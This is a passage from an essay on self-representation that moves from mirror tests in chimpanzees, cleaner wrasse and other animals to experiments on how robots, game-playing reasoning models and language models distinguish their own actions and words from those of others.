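The comparison with a lamp switch is also incomplete. Once the player knows which figure is his, he has a reason to press a key when a monster approaches it, when a wall is in front of it, or when he reads that it has run out of arrows. The fourth robot's trial move changed how it used information about R3 in the same way. But the robot's entry referred to the robot itself, whereas the player's figure only stands in for him. The games therefore test whether someone can find the right candidate, but they don't settle what makes a representation a representation of oneself.

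### Later machines

The algorithms of 2023 learned each game from scratch, whereas newer systems start with a great deal of general knowledge. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they act. The models played games that 32 people had learned while in a brain scanner. Both the people and the models could identify objects only by features such as colour and position, and had to discover what each object did by playing.

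The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while the deep reinforcement learning programs needed far more. The proportion of levels solved varied widely.

| Player | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| People | 75% |
| Best reasoning model | 65% |
| Weakest reasoning model | 11% |
| DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning program | 28% |
| EMPA, a program with hand-coded knowledge of the possible rules | 64% |

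These games did not isolate self-finding. The players also had to learn about keys, doors and enemies, and an object with a distinctive colour is easier to follow than one of several identical figures. Still, a model that regularly lost track of what it controlled could hardly have solved 65 per cent of the levels. EMPA's score also suggests how much it helps to know in advance what kinds of things a game may contain.

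After winning a level once, people needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Botos and colleagues found that the models took more steps mostly because they repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their written reasoning. Some smaller models also failed to react when other characters were in new places. In O'Keefe's terms, the models followed a learned route when they could have used a map. They had presumably found out which figure was theirs but made poor use of its location. The habit was weaker in larger models of one family and almost absent in the other family.

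*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of games with no instructions or stated goal. According to *Twin* (2026), people clear these games completely. A strong model scored 7.8 per cent playing directly and 61.1 per cent working through standard software for writing and running code. Much of its difficulty in direct play must therefore have come from how it recorded and tested what it saw. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) says that to progress reliably, a player needs, among other things, to learn what its actions control, but warns that winning a level can leave competing explanations open. For example, if two blocks always move together, a player can win while believing that it controls the wrong one.

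Some tests separate knowledge of the surroundings from knowledge of the agent more directly. In *Self in Space* (2026), 26 models answered questions about video from drones. Most did better on tasks about space than on those labelled "self-awareness", which concern the drone as an agent. That label overstates what the tasks test, since a model that only answers questions about a video cannot try a move and see what happens. Mirror tests are fairer when the agent can move. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and Lepri (2026) found that mainly the stronger models could identify themselves in such a test.

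Finding one's way therefore requires picking oneself out only when the available information leaves open which position is one's own. The ant's information never leaves this open, and the rat's probably seldom does. A player among identical figures has to work out which one is his before he can use its position. But he does this by comparing the figures' movements with his own commands, which he could already use without identifying anyone. The comparison links those commands to a figure that other people can also see and tell him about.

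## What recognising oneself in a mirror shows

An animal that works out that the figure following its movements in a mirror is an image of itself seems to make the same discovery as Mach on the omnibus. Many psychologists have therefore treated this discovery as the step from representing what is in fact oneself to representing it as oneself. Most of the evidence comes from the *mark test*, in which an experimenter secretly puts a spot of colour on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror.

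### The chimpanzees

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup published the mirror test in 1970. *Wild recognition* (2025) notes that the child psychologist Beulah Amsterdam devised it independently. Gallup's subjects were four wild-born chimpanzees, according to the history *Simian Selves* (2026). In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, Gallup describes keeping each of them alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, bobbing, calling and threatening it. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of themselves they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces.

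Gallup worried that other people would not trust his impressions. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear with red dye. The dye had no smell, and he had tried it on his own skin to make sure he could not feel it. When the chimpanzees woke, he counted how often they touched the marks without a mirror, then brought the mirror back and counted again. The total rose more than 25-fold. Some chimpanzees also inspected or sniffed the fingers that had touched the marks, although the dye had long since dried.

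Gallup needed the first count because chimpanzees often touch their faces anyway. He also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. When he gave them one, they ignored the dye and behaved as if facing another chimpanzee. So the sight of a marked face does not by itself make a chimpanzee touch its own face.

The important part is where the chimpanzee puts its hand. The red patch appears to be on a face behind the glass, and a chimpanzee that took this for someone else's face might threaten it, reach for the glass or look behind the mirror. If the chimpanzee touches its own brow instead, it is applying what it saw in the mirror to its own body. Mach did this only in thought, whereas the chimpanzee also acts on it, as Perry did with his torn sack.

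### Anaesthetic and arithmetic

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suspected that the anaesthetic might explain the result. The period without the mirror always came first, and a drowsy chimpanzee may touch its face less. As it recovers, it could touch its face more whether or not there is a mirror. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, also objected that Gallup reported only totals for the whole group. The averages given in later studies were much less impressive. Thirty chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. In a study of eleven others, the averages were 3.3 without a mirror and 2.9 with one.

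The number of touches varied widely between individuals, so these averages could hide a few chimpanzees that recognised themselves among many that did not. The chimpanzees that were new to mirrors had also recovered from an anaesthetic but never touched the marks, though Heyes considered this control inadequate. Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997) defended the original conclusion in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*.

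Heyes proposed a better experiment. Observers would count touches to the marked brow and ear and to the unmarked brow and ear, with and without the mirror. Recovery from an anaesthetic should increase touches to all four places. Only an animal that had seen the marks in the mirror should touch the marked places more than the unmarked ones, and only when the mirror was there. Nobody would be in the room during the test, in case the chimpanzees picked up hints from the observers.

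### A fish that scrapes its throat

Some of the clearest results of this kind come from the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish about seven centimetres long. It eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, so it is good at noticing odd spots and has a reason to care about them. Kohda and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, point out the further advantage that a wrasse removes parasites from other fish and from itself in different ways. It bites a parasite off another fish, but has to scrape its own throat on a rock or the bottom of the tank to get something off it. If it took its reflection for another fish, it should bite the glass, which would count as failing the mark test.

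In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022), all 14 new fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark there, but only when a mirror was present. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023), all ten fish passed the mark test after a week with a mirror. The researchers injected a brown mark under the skin of each fish's throat at night and filmed the fish the next morning, first with the mirror covered and then with it uncovered.

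| Scrapes per hour | No mark, mirror visible | Mark, mirror covered | Mark, mirror visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throat | 0 | 0 | 2.85 |
| Face and rest of body | 3.05 | 3.20 | 3.15 |

This is close to the pattern Heyes asked for. The fish scraped the rest of their bodies at the same rate throughout, so they did not simply become restless when they saw the mirror.

The primatologist Frans de Waal was cautious about the first wrasse study in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019). The fish swam upside down and repeated odd movements hundreds of times a day in front of the mirror, and he thought it speculative to say they were testing whether the reflection copied them. He also thought it generous to describe a fish near a mirror as inspecting itself. The later studies make it hard to doubt that the fish use the mirror to find the mark, but leave open how they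 interpret the fish they see in it.

### Photographs

Kohda and colleagues tested this with still photographs. Wrasse attack strangers, so the number of attacks indicates whether a fish takes a photograph for an intruder. They made some pictures by putting one fish's face on another's body, and reversed each fish's own face to match what it had seen in the mirror. The table gives the average number of aggressive acts in five minutes.

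| Photograph | Before seeing a mirror | After passing the mark test |
|---|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face, stranger's body | Not tested | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | Not tested | 19.0 |

The fish had evidently learned what its own face looked like, but it might have stopped attacking that face only because it was familiar. The researchers therefore compared its response to its own face with its response to the face of a neighbouring fish it hadn't seen for a day, a separation that normally makes a wrasse more hostile. Eight fish made an average of 1.5 aggressive acts towards their own face, 9.1 towards the neighbour's and 17.5 towards a stranger's. This doesn't fully rule out familiarity, because the fish had lived with a mirror for months and had known the neighbour for only a few days.

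The last experiment is harder to explain by familiarity. Kohda and colleagues took eight wrasse that had seen a mirror but had never been marked, and showed each a photograph of itself with a brown mark on the throat. Six of the eight scraped their own unmarked throats. None did so when they saw their own photograph without a mark, or a familiar fish with one. The numbers are small, and one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, while three others scraped only once in an hour. Still, the mistake is striking, much like seeing a stain on one's shirt in a photograph and brushing at the shirt one is wearing now.

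### Three explanations of a pass

Gallup thought his chimpanzees had a rudimentary concept of self, provided that self-recognition implies such a concept. His critics deny that it does. An animal with a concept of itself should be able to use what it sees in the mirror for more than touching or scraping a mark on its body. Suppose a wrasse watches a large fish chase away every wrasse that has a green stripe. An experimenter then gives the watching wrasse a green stripe that it can see only in the mirror. If it starts avoiding the large fish after looking in the mirror, it has applied to itself something it learned about others.

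Nobody seems to have done this experiment, but research by Kobayashi and others suggests the same conclusion. Science 2.0's *Study* (2024) reports that wrasse that had a mirror checked their body size before fights with bigger opponents. A fish that does this uses the reflection to decide what *it* should do about another fish. But size is a fact about the body, so an animal with a good representation of its body and no concept of itself might do the same.

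The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed a simpler explanation. An animal feels its arm go up and at the same moment sees an arm go up in the glass. By matching the movements it feels with those it sees, it comes to treat the visible body as a guide to the one it feels. On his account, the animal has done much the same as the fourth robot did with its trial move. Heyes (1996), in *Self-recognition in primates*, disagrees with Mitchell about the evidence, but both doubt that a concept of self explains recognition.

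In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse before the fish had ever seen a mirror. Seven first attacked the reflection. All nine then spent time leaning towards the glass, lining themselves up with it, or watching it while swimming away, which the researchers interpret as testing whether the image copied them. Each fish made between 5 and 46 of these movements, with a median of 10. Six of the nine scraped at the mark within two hours, and always made their first scrape after the last of these movements.

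Sogawa and colleagues argue that recognition this fast cannot come from associative learning, so the fish must have been self-aware before they saw the mirror. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (2025) points out that animals go straight to the mark without training or trial and error. But matching movements can also be fast, as when a player finds his own figure among identical ones in a few key presses. To match the reflection's movements to their own, the fish must already have had information about their own movements. That information need not have been a thought about themselves, just as the third robot's reading was not a thought about itself.

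The photographs show that wrasse can recognise themselves without matching movements at the time, because a photograph does not move. They may still have needed to match movements earlier to learn whose face it was, as Kohda and colleagues suggest. Researchers could test this by replacing the mirror with a screen on which a stranger's face copies everything the fish does. If the fish later spared that stranger's photograph and attacked its own, it would have used movement to learn which face to count as its own. People might make the same mistake, so this result would not show that the fish lacked a concept of self. A simpler test would show the fish its own image on the screen, delayed by a few seconds. A fish that relied only on matching should stop scraping, whereas one that knew its face might carry on.

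The third explanation lies between these two. An animal may represent its own body, including where each part is and how to reach it, and learn to use the mirror as another source of information about that body. This takes more than matching movements, because a chimpanzee has to use a red patch in the mirror to find the right spot on its brow, which it can't see directly. But it doesn't require the animal to think of itself as one individual among many. Heyes prefers the term "mirror-guided body inspection", and argues that even clear evidence of it would not imply a self-concept. This explanation would be the best of the three if an animal found new marks accurately at the first attempt, even from still pictures, but never learned to keep its green stripe away from the large fish.

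This explanation already seems the best for the wrasse. The marked photograph led the fish to its own throat although there was no movement to match, and so far nobody has shown that the fish can use such information for anything unconnected with its body. But neither of the simpler explanations easily accounts for monkeys, which feel their own movements and see well, yet usually fail the mirror test. Gallup gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it still showed no convincing sign of recognising itself. If monkeys lack only a concept of self, however, it is surprising that a wrasse should have one. A study by Chang and others, which Sogawa and colleagues cite, suggests that untrained monkeys may instead lack a precise link between what they see in a mirror and what they feel on their bodies. Monkeys that learned this link went on to recognise themselves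 spontaneously.

### Finding food with a mirror

Monkeys can learn to use a mirror to find other things, turning away from the reflection of a person or a piece of food to go to the real one. Povinelli (1989) found that Asian elephants used a mirror to find hidden food but showed no sign of recognising themselves. *Octopuses Use Mirrors to Find Food* (2026) reports that researchers at Dartmouth College trained octopuses to find food that they could not see directly, and that the animals picked the right place about 73 per cent of the time. They used the reflection alone, according to Bradford's *Crabs can't hide from an octopus with a mirror* (2026). Mary Kieseler, the lead author, says that no one had previously shown this in an invertebrate.

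An octopus that finds a crab this way has used the mirror skilfully without having to recognise anything as itself. We can work out how much it would have to add by giving R3 a mirror. R3 is at (2,3) as before, and the mirror runs north to south, eight metres east of it. Measured from R3, a battery at (2,4) appears in the glass at (14,4), as far behind the mirror as it really is in front. To find the real battery, R3 subtracts the first number from 16, which is twice the distance to the mirror:

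16 − 14 = 2, so the battery is at (2,4).

R3 also sees a robot with a red spot, at (16,0). The same rule gives

16 − 16 = 0, so that robot is at (0,0).

But R3 is at (0,0). If it also followed Anderson and Perlis's rule of recording whatever is at the origin under its own name, it would record that R3 has a red spot. It could then pass the mark test without moving, matching anything, or having seen its own face before.

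An animal that can use a mirror to find food may therefore be close to using one to find its own brow, but it could still fail. A monkey may not know anything as general as the subtraction rule. If it has only learned to turn round when it sees food in the mirror, that habit will never lead it to its own face. Or it may know the rule but not apply it to anything that looks like a monkey, because the sight of a strange monkey makes it threaten or look away. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by sticking a grape to the top of the monkey's head. A monkey that reached up for the grape would be using the rule on its own body, and the grape would give it a much stronger motive than a spot of dye.

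Sogawa and colleagues suspect that animals that use mirrors as tools have already recognised themselves, and that the mark test has missed it. Part of their evidence is the order of events in their wrasse. On the third and fourth days, after the scraping had begun, three fish picked up pieces of shrimp, dropped them beside the mirror and followed the reflections down. This is a good reason to look for the same order in other species. But R3 could use its subtraction rule on batteries for years without ever applying it to the robot it sees in the mirror, so success with hidden food is not itself evidence of recognition.

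### Why failure shows little

An animal that fails the mark test may not have seen the mark, may not mind it, or may be unable to touch it. In the 2022 wrasse study, the fish did not scrape at blue or green marks, although the same species reliably scraped at brown ones, which look more like parasites. If the experimenters had chosen blue, they would have concluded that the fish could not recognise themselves.

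Suarez and Gallup (1981), in *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas*, tried to rule out lack of interest as the reason for failure by checking separately that gorillas would touch such marks. The gorillas still failed the mirror test. Other gorillas have since passed, and so has an Asian elephant. Individuals may differ, so the first results may have been right about the animals tested. De Veer and van den Bos (1999), in *A critical review of methodology and interpretation of mirror self-recognition research*, concluded that it was not yet clear whether failures came from the method or from a real lack of ability.

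A study of beluga whales shows how hard it can be to decide whether an animal recognises itself. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analysed films the team made in 2001 of four whales at the New York Aquarium. Two took little interest in the mirror, and one of them may have had cataracts. The other two, Natasha and her daughter Maris, blew bubbles in front of it and bit them, and rolled over while watching it. Trainers then marked these two with black lipstick, or with a colourless substitute to give the same touch without a visible mark. Whales cannot touch a mark with a finger, so a whale passed if it turned the marked part of its body towards the mirror.

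Natasha passed one of the 13 tests that the researchers could analyse, and Maris passed none of 15. In the test she passed, Natasha had a mark behind her right ear and turned that side to the mirror for 187 of the 220 seconds she spent there, compared with 8 of 23 seconds before the marking. She never turned the places with colourless marks to the mirror. She may have recognised herself and then lost interest, as chimpanzees also do in repeated tests, or she may have passed by chance, given the number of tests. The other 27 results are little evidence against self-recognition in either whale, because each whale came to the mirror after marking in only three of her tests.

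Familiarity with mirrors also matters. Clear reflections are rare in the wild, and an animal may need time to learn what a mirror does. People may need time too. Gallup mentions adults who gained their sight through an operation and at first responded to their reflections as if they were other people, but nobody would conclude that these adults had no idea of themselves. Children do not begin to recognise themselves in a mirror until they are nearly two, though they feed themselves and avoid edges long before that.

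### What each view should make of a pass

On the minimal view, a monkey that threatens its own reflection already represents itself, because the monkey it sees in the mirror is itself. An animal that passes the mirror test also discovers that it is seeing itself. This discovery may be important, but on the minimal view, self-representation does not require it.

Those who think self-representation depends on a tie to action should be more impressed when an animal passes the mirror test, but they have no reason to say that self-representation begins there. A chimpanzee that scratches an itch is already acting on information about its own body. When it passes the test, it begins to connect a new kind of information to the same self-notion, as Valjean did when he remembered that he was prisoner 24601. An animal that fails may have an equally good self-notion but never have connected what it sees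 in the mirror to it.

The mirror test poses a difficulty for philosophers who hold that perception doesn't represent the self. While a chimpanzee still threatens its reflection, the red brow could be its own or another animal's, and telling one's own case from another's is supposed to require a symbol for oneself. These philosophers could reply that the symbol is needed only briefly, if at all. A driver who glances in the rear-view mirror sees a car behind without first seeing it in front and working out where it really is. Similarly, a chimpanzee that is used to mirrors might see "a red mark on the brow" without representing whose brow it is, just as an itch doesn't represent whose itch it is. The wrasse's responses to photographs are harder to explain this way, because the fish reacted differently to the same mark on two different faces.

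The wrasse should encourage those who believe in self-representation without concepts. A fish that connects a face, a mark and a place on its own throat, and keeps them apart from what it knows about its neighbour, has something like a small self-file. They would still want to see the fish use this file for something new, such as avoiding the large fish because of a green stripe.

On the most demanding view, passing the mark test does not show that a chimpanzee thinks of the marked body as *me*. Recognising oneself would have to rest on thoughts about oneself that involve no recognition, and the test does not show whether the chimpanzee has any, or whether it could think of itself as asleep or as born before its neighbour. The chimpanzee may have found out which body in the room has the red brow, but think of that body only as the one its hand can reach without looking.

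## Machines that tell their own words from those of others

A chimpanzee at a mirror has to work out which of the bodies it sees is its own. A machine that holds conversations has a similar task with words, because it wrote some of the sentences it reads. Researchers can check whether something inside such a machine distinguishes the sentences it wrote from the others, even when the machine cannot report that it wrote them.

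### A robot that hears itself speak

*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, 2015) describes three small humanoid robots acting out a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In the puzzle, each robot swallows a pill that either does nothing or makes it unable to speak. The experimenters tapped the robots on the head instead and secretly muted two of them. When asked "Which pill did you receive?", each robot failed to work out the answer and tried to say "I don't know". Only the unmuted robot made a sound, and after hearing itself, it announced that it could prove it had not received the dumbing pill.

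The robot proves that it did not take the dumbing pill from two premises: a robot that takes the pill cannot speak afterwards, and this robot has just spoken. The programmers supplied the first premise, the rules of inference and a special symbol for "I". In a simulated version of the test, they supplied the second premise too. After the simulated robot displayed "I don't know", they gave it a formula stating that it had itself just said so, instead of having it hear a voice and recognise it as its own. REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a reply from a research project in Utrecht, objected that the robots needed only simple logic and a memory of what they had said.

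The hard part would have been recognising the voice, because all three robots tried to say the same words at the same moment. A muted robot that compared its command with what it heard would have found a match and wrongly concluded that it had spoken. The fourth robot's trial move would fail in the same way if every robot on the floor rolled east together. A sensor in each robot's loudspeaker would solve the problem, because it could detect only that robot's voice, just as JP-B4's elbow sensor could detect only JP-B4's elbow. The experiment therefore shows what a robot can do with a premise about itself, but not how it could acquire one.

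### One text in three places

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, predict the next word of a text from the words before it. A chatbot receives the whole conversation as one long text, in which labels mark each message as belonging to the user, the "system" (the operator's instructions) or the assistant (the model's own part).

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, used these labels to test 25 models that anyone can inspect. They wrote 150 short descriptions, such as a list of entries in a ledger, with no "I" or "you" and no instructions. They placed each description in a conversation as a message from the assistant, the user and the system in turn. The wording stayed the same, so only the label and any formatting that came with it could make a difference.

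Li and colleagues looked for a *self-index*, an internal difference that marks a message as the model's own. They compare it to the signal that suppresses a singing cricket's response to its own chirps. They also looked for the ability to recognise the message as one's own, which they compare to passing the mirror test. They call this ability self-reference, but "recognition" is a safer name, because a symbol can refer to a system that doesn't recognise itself.

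To find the mark, they measured how differently a model represents the three versions of a text. A model turns each message into long lists of numbers at each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and one can measure the distance *D* between two such lists. For the assistant's version (A), compared with the user's (U) and the system's (S), the study uses the ratio

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

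Suppose U and S are 2 units apart and A is 8 units from each. Then R_A is 2/8 = 0.25, while the same ratio for the user's version is 8/5 = 1.6. R_A is low because A is farther from U and S than they are from each other. A layer carries the mark if A has the lowest of the three ratios in at least 80 per cent of the test texts, and a model carries it if at least one layer after the first third of its depth does.

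To test recognition, Li and colleagues asked each model whether "you", the user or the system had written a message. A model passed if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for its own messages than for the user's or the system's.

| | Recognises its own messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the mark | 7 models | 6 models |
| Does not carry the mark | 0 models | 12 models |

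If the mark were unrelated to recognition, the probability that all seven successful models were among the thirteen with the mark would be C(13,7)/C(25,7) = 1,716/480,700, or about 0.004.

A few models lie close to the cut-offs. GLM-4.6V-Flash has the mark at every layer but, after written reasoning, identified only 9 per cent of its own messages as its own, and none of the others, so it failed by one point. Moonlight-16B-A3B counts as having no mark, yet it gave "you" a higher probability when the message was its own in 136 of the 150 texts. It would count as having a mark if the threshold were 70 per cent of texts instead of 80, so it probably has a weak mark and weak recognition. Microsoft's phi-4 is a clearer case of a mark without recognition. It has the mark at 35 of its 40 layers, but it gave "you" a probability of 0.04 for its own messages and 0.03 for the others.

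So a system can mark its own case without being able to report it. Whether the mark is a representation depends on whether it guides what the system does. In the six models that have the mark but fail to recognise their own messages, changing the label from an outside source to the assistant altered the prediction of the next word by a median of 1.3 times as much as changing it from user to system. The median ratio was 5.1 in the models that recognise their own messages and 0.46 in those with neither the mark nor recognition. The mark in the six models carries information but seems to guide rather little, which fits Musholt's description of implicit self-related information better than it fits a self-token.

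### Editing the mark

Li and colleagues also changed the mark directly in six of the seven models that recognise their own messages. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which a text's numbers changed most when its label changed from user to assistant. They then overwrote only the values along those directions. In a toy case with three numbers, where only the first carries the mark, a text might be (5,2,7) as the model's own message and (1,3,7) as the user's. Removing the mark from the model's own message gives (1,2,7).

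Without the mark, the models almost stopped claiming their own messages. The rate for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, fell from 99 per cent to about 3 per cent. Adding the mark to a user's messages increased the share that the same model claimed from none to about half. Changing eight random directions had much less effect, and the edited models could still multiply two numbers or find the last number in the message. But adding the mark to a user's messages raised the share claimed by GLM-5.3-Flash only from none to about 3 per cent. Recognition in these models evidently depends on the mark, though in some it also needs something else.

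A guessing game tested whether the mark also affects what a model does when nobody asks who wrote a message. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other guesses it. A message in the conversation announces, for example, "I'm the setter for this game." The model should reply "Go ahead" if it wrote that message, and guess a number if the user did. By Kaplan's rule, "I" refers to whoever wrote the message, so the model has to work out who that is to play the right role.

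The table shows, in percentage points, how editing changed the share of games in which a model acted as the setter under the more explicit of two sets of instructions.

| Model | Mark removed from its own message | Mark added to the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | −100 | +20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −36 | +72 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | +66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering at once | 0 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | −4 | 0 |

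The effects are uneven, perhaps because the edits left the label itself in place and a model could still use it. But every change is in the direction expected if the model used the mark to determine whose "I" it was reading.

This supports the action view. In these models, the mark functions partly as a self-token, because it helps determine whether a statement containing "I" changes what the model does next. The game also supports the suspicion of verbal tests that goes with this view. Two models that narrowly pass the recognition test acted as the setter in nearly every trial game, whoever had written the message. They could say whose message it was but did not act accordingly. Li and colleagues did not play the game with the six models that have the mark but fail to recognise their messages, so nobody knows whether any of them acts on a mark it cannot report.

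### A place in the conversation

The researchers wrote every text in these experiments, so when a model answered "you" about the ledger, it identified the label correctly but not the writer. The model therefore treats words as its own because of their position in the conversation. Anyone who can put words in that position can mislead it, much as someone could mislead one of Anscombe's people by painting "A" on another person's wrist.

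Li and colleagues reply that a chatbot in ordinary use has no other record of what it wrote. This is fair, and Perry's theory allows for it, because a self-notion collects information from sources that *normally* concern oneself. But the mark can depend on superficial details. In Qwen3.8-27B, the standard layout adds an empty space for reasoning to the assistant's messages only. When Li and colleagues left out this space and had the model answer immediately, the mark remained at 9 of 64 layers instead of all 64, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The mark weakened less when the model reasoned first.

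Other experiments tested whether models respond differently to words they really did produce. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same questions. Every model predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own answer than when reading another model's. All the answers appeared in the assistant's position, so position cannot explain the difference. The effect was roughly absent in the smallest models they tried and strongest in the largest.

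G. and Lindsey found that a model uses something other than this signal when someone asks whether it wrote a text. They asked a model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and sometimes started its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model usually detected the interference. They then replaced what it had stored while reading the question with what it would have stored if the question had been about haggis, and it mostly stopped reporting any interference. It had apparently compared the answer with its earlier intention, as the fourth robot compared the list with its own command. The part of the model's activity that tracks how surprising the words are helps to explain why it is more confident in its own text, but it did not affect whether the model reported interference.

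Philosophers who hold that perception contains only implicit information about the self have to explain how a creature moves from that information to thoughts with "I" in them. Li's models seem to make this step by reading the mark. G. and Lindsey's model also had an implicit signal, but its reports did not use it. Finding both an implicit signal and a correct report in the same system therefore doesn't show that the report came from the signal.

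Models are also often poor at reporting whether they wrote a text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed, with some models recognising their own text and others choosing whichever answer they rated best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models rarely identified themselves as the author of any text, and they did little better than chance at naming which of ten models had produced one. A model that has learned to disclaim authorship will fail such a test even if its internal states distinguish its own text from that of others.

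### Which machine does "I" pick out?

A chatbot's "I" might refer to a machine, to a character the machine plays, or to nothing. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) proposes a *Reference Condition*, under which a first-person report is about the system that produced it only if its "I" refers to that system. She tested this on two families of small models at many stages of their training.

Developers first train a model to continue ordinary text and only later to answer as an assistant. Before that later training, Pythia-410M produced 42,500 continuations, of which 62 contained a first-person statement by an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. A second model, OLMo 2, was trained on more text about chatbots and produced 765 such statements, but 74 per cent of them came when it was continuing a story about a chatbot. It could write a chatbot's lines without describing itself,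 as a novelist can write "I was born in prison" for a character.

After the assistant training, OLMo 2 used "I" to refer to an AI far more often, but it did not describe itself consistently. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with riverside walks and birdsong. When Šekrst removed the labels that mark the assistant's turn, the share of continuations with a first-person statement by an AI fell from 33.8 to 5.2 per cent. As in Li's experiments, the results depended heavily on the position in the conversation.

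This instability does not show that the trained model's "I" fails to refer to the model, and Šekrst does not claim otherwise. Heimson believes he is Hume, but his "I" still refers to Heimson. On the minimal view, the diary could be a series of false statements about a machine, or it could be fiction whose "I" belongs to a character. Kaplan's rule cannot settle which, because applying it requires knowing who is speaking. On the action view, we can decide by checking whether the model's "I" statements affect what it does next. In the guessing game, "I'm the setter" in a model's own message did affect its next move. That is a reason to take that "I" as referring to the system that makes the move, at least in those models, which are much larger than Šekrst's.

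Even then, it may be unclear what counts as the system. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had one model summarise news articles while playing various characters, then asked it in its usual assistant role whether it had written the summaries. It claimed 89 per cent of those it had written as a librarian and 5 per cent of those it had written as a pirate. It was just as ready to claim summaries written by an earlier version of itself, from before the assistant training. When the model denies writing the pirate's summaries, it is wrong if "you" in the question means the machine, but right if "you" means the assistant character. Perry could assume that his self-notion and his body belonged to the same person, but a machine that plays several characters may have to keep track, for each one, of who said what.

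### Signals between machines that have never read "I"

A chatbot could have learned how to use "I" entirely from human writing. To avoid this, Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of simple programs, or agents, that start with no language. Each agent is in one of three private states, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step it sends one of six signals with no preset meaning or stays silent. To earn the reward, it must act correctly on both its own state and its partner's, so it needs to learn its partner's state from the signals.

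Wu and Xiao call a signal *indexical* if it meets three conditions:

1. It carries much more information about the sender's state than about anyone else's.
2. The sender uses the same code whatever else is going on.
3. Performance drops if the signals stop.

The agents' signals met all three. With communication, agents acted correctly on their partner's state 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without it, which is what guessing would give. Each pair also invented its own code. An agent matched with one from another pair gained almost nothing on average from the signals, and often did worse than without them.

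The definition captures a similarity between the signals and "I am in state two". In both cases, one rule yields different contents for different senders. But a thermometer that sends its reading down a wire could also meet the definition. The receiving agent knows whose state a signal describes because it knows which channel the signal came through, so no part of the signal has to stand for the sender. The woman who phoned her brother likewise knew which city's rain he meant. These signals are better examples of an unarticulated constituent than of "I".

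A further experiment comes closer to self-representation. Wu and Xiao gave each agent an echo of its own last signal, but replaced a quarter of the echoes with random ones. Agents learned to speak again when the echo was wrong. Forcing a mismatch raised the probability of speaking at the next step by 23 percentage points. When the echo came from a different round of the game, and so was unrelated to what the agent had just sent, agents learned to ignore it.

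In those tests, the echo arrived in its own slot, so the agent never had to work out whose signal it was. Wu and Xiao therefore trained five more pairs in which both agents' signals arrived together, in random order and without labels. The first robot had the same problem, but with five entries instead of two. Changing an agent's own signal raised its probability of speaking again by 24 percentage points, while changing the partner's raised it by 7. The agents had largely learned to tell which signal was theirs, presumably by comparing both with what they had meant to send. They might also have recognised the partner's signal and treated the other as their own.

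An agent that does this distinguishes its own case from another's and acts on the difference, so it has more than the third robot, whose information was only ever about itself. It still doesn't need a lasting symbol for itself, because a memory of its last signal is enough to identify the next echo. Its language doesn't need "I" either, as long as every signal describes the sender. If the agents also had to pass on news about a third agent, "state two" could refer to the sender's state or someone else's, and a signal that meant "this is about me" would become useful.
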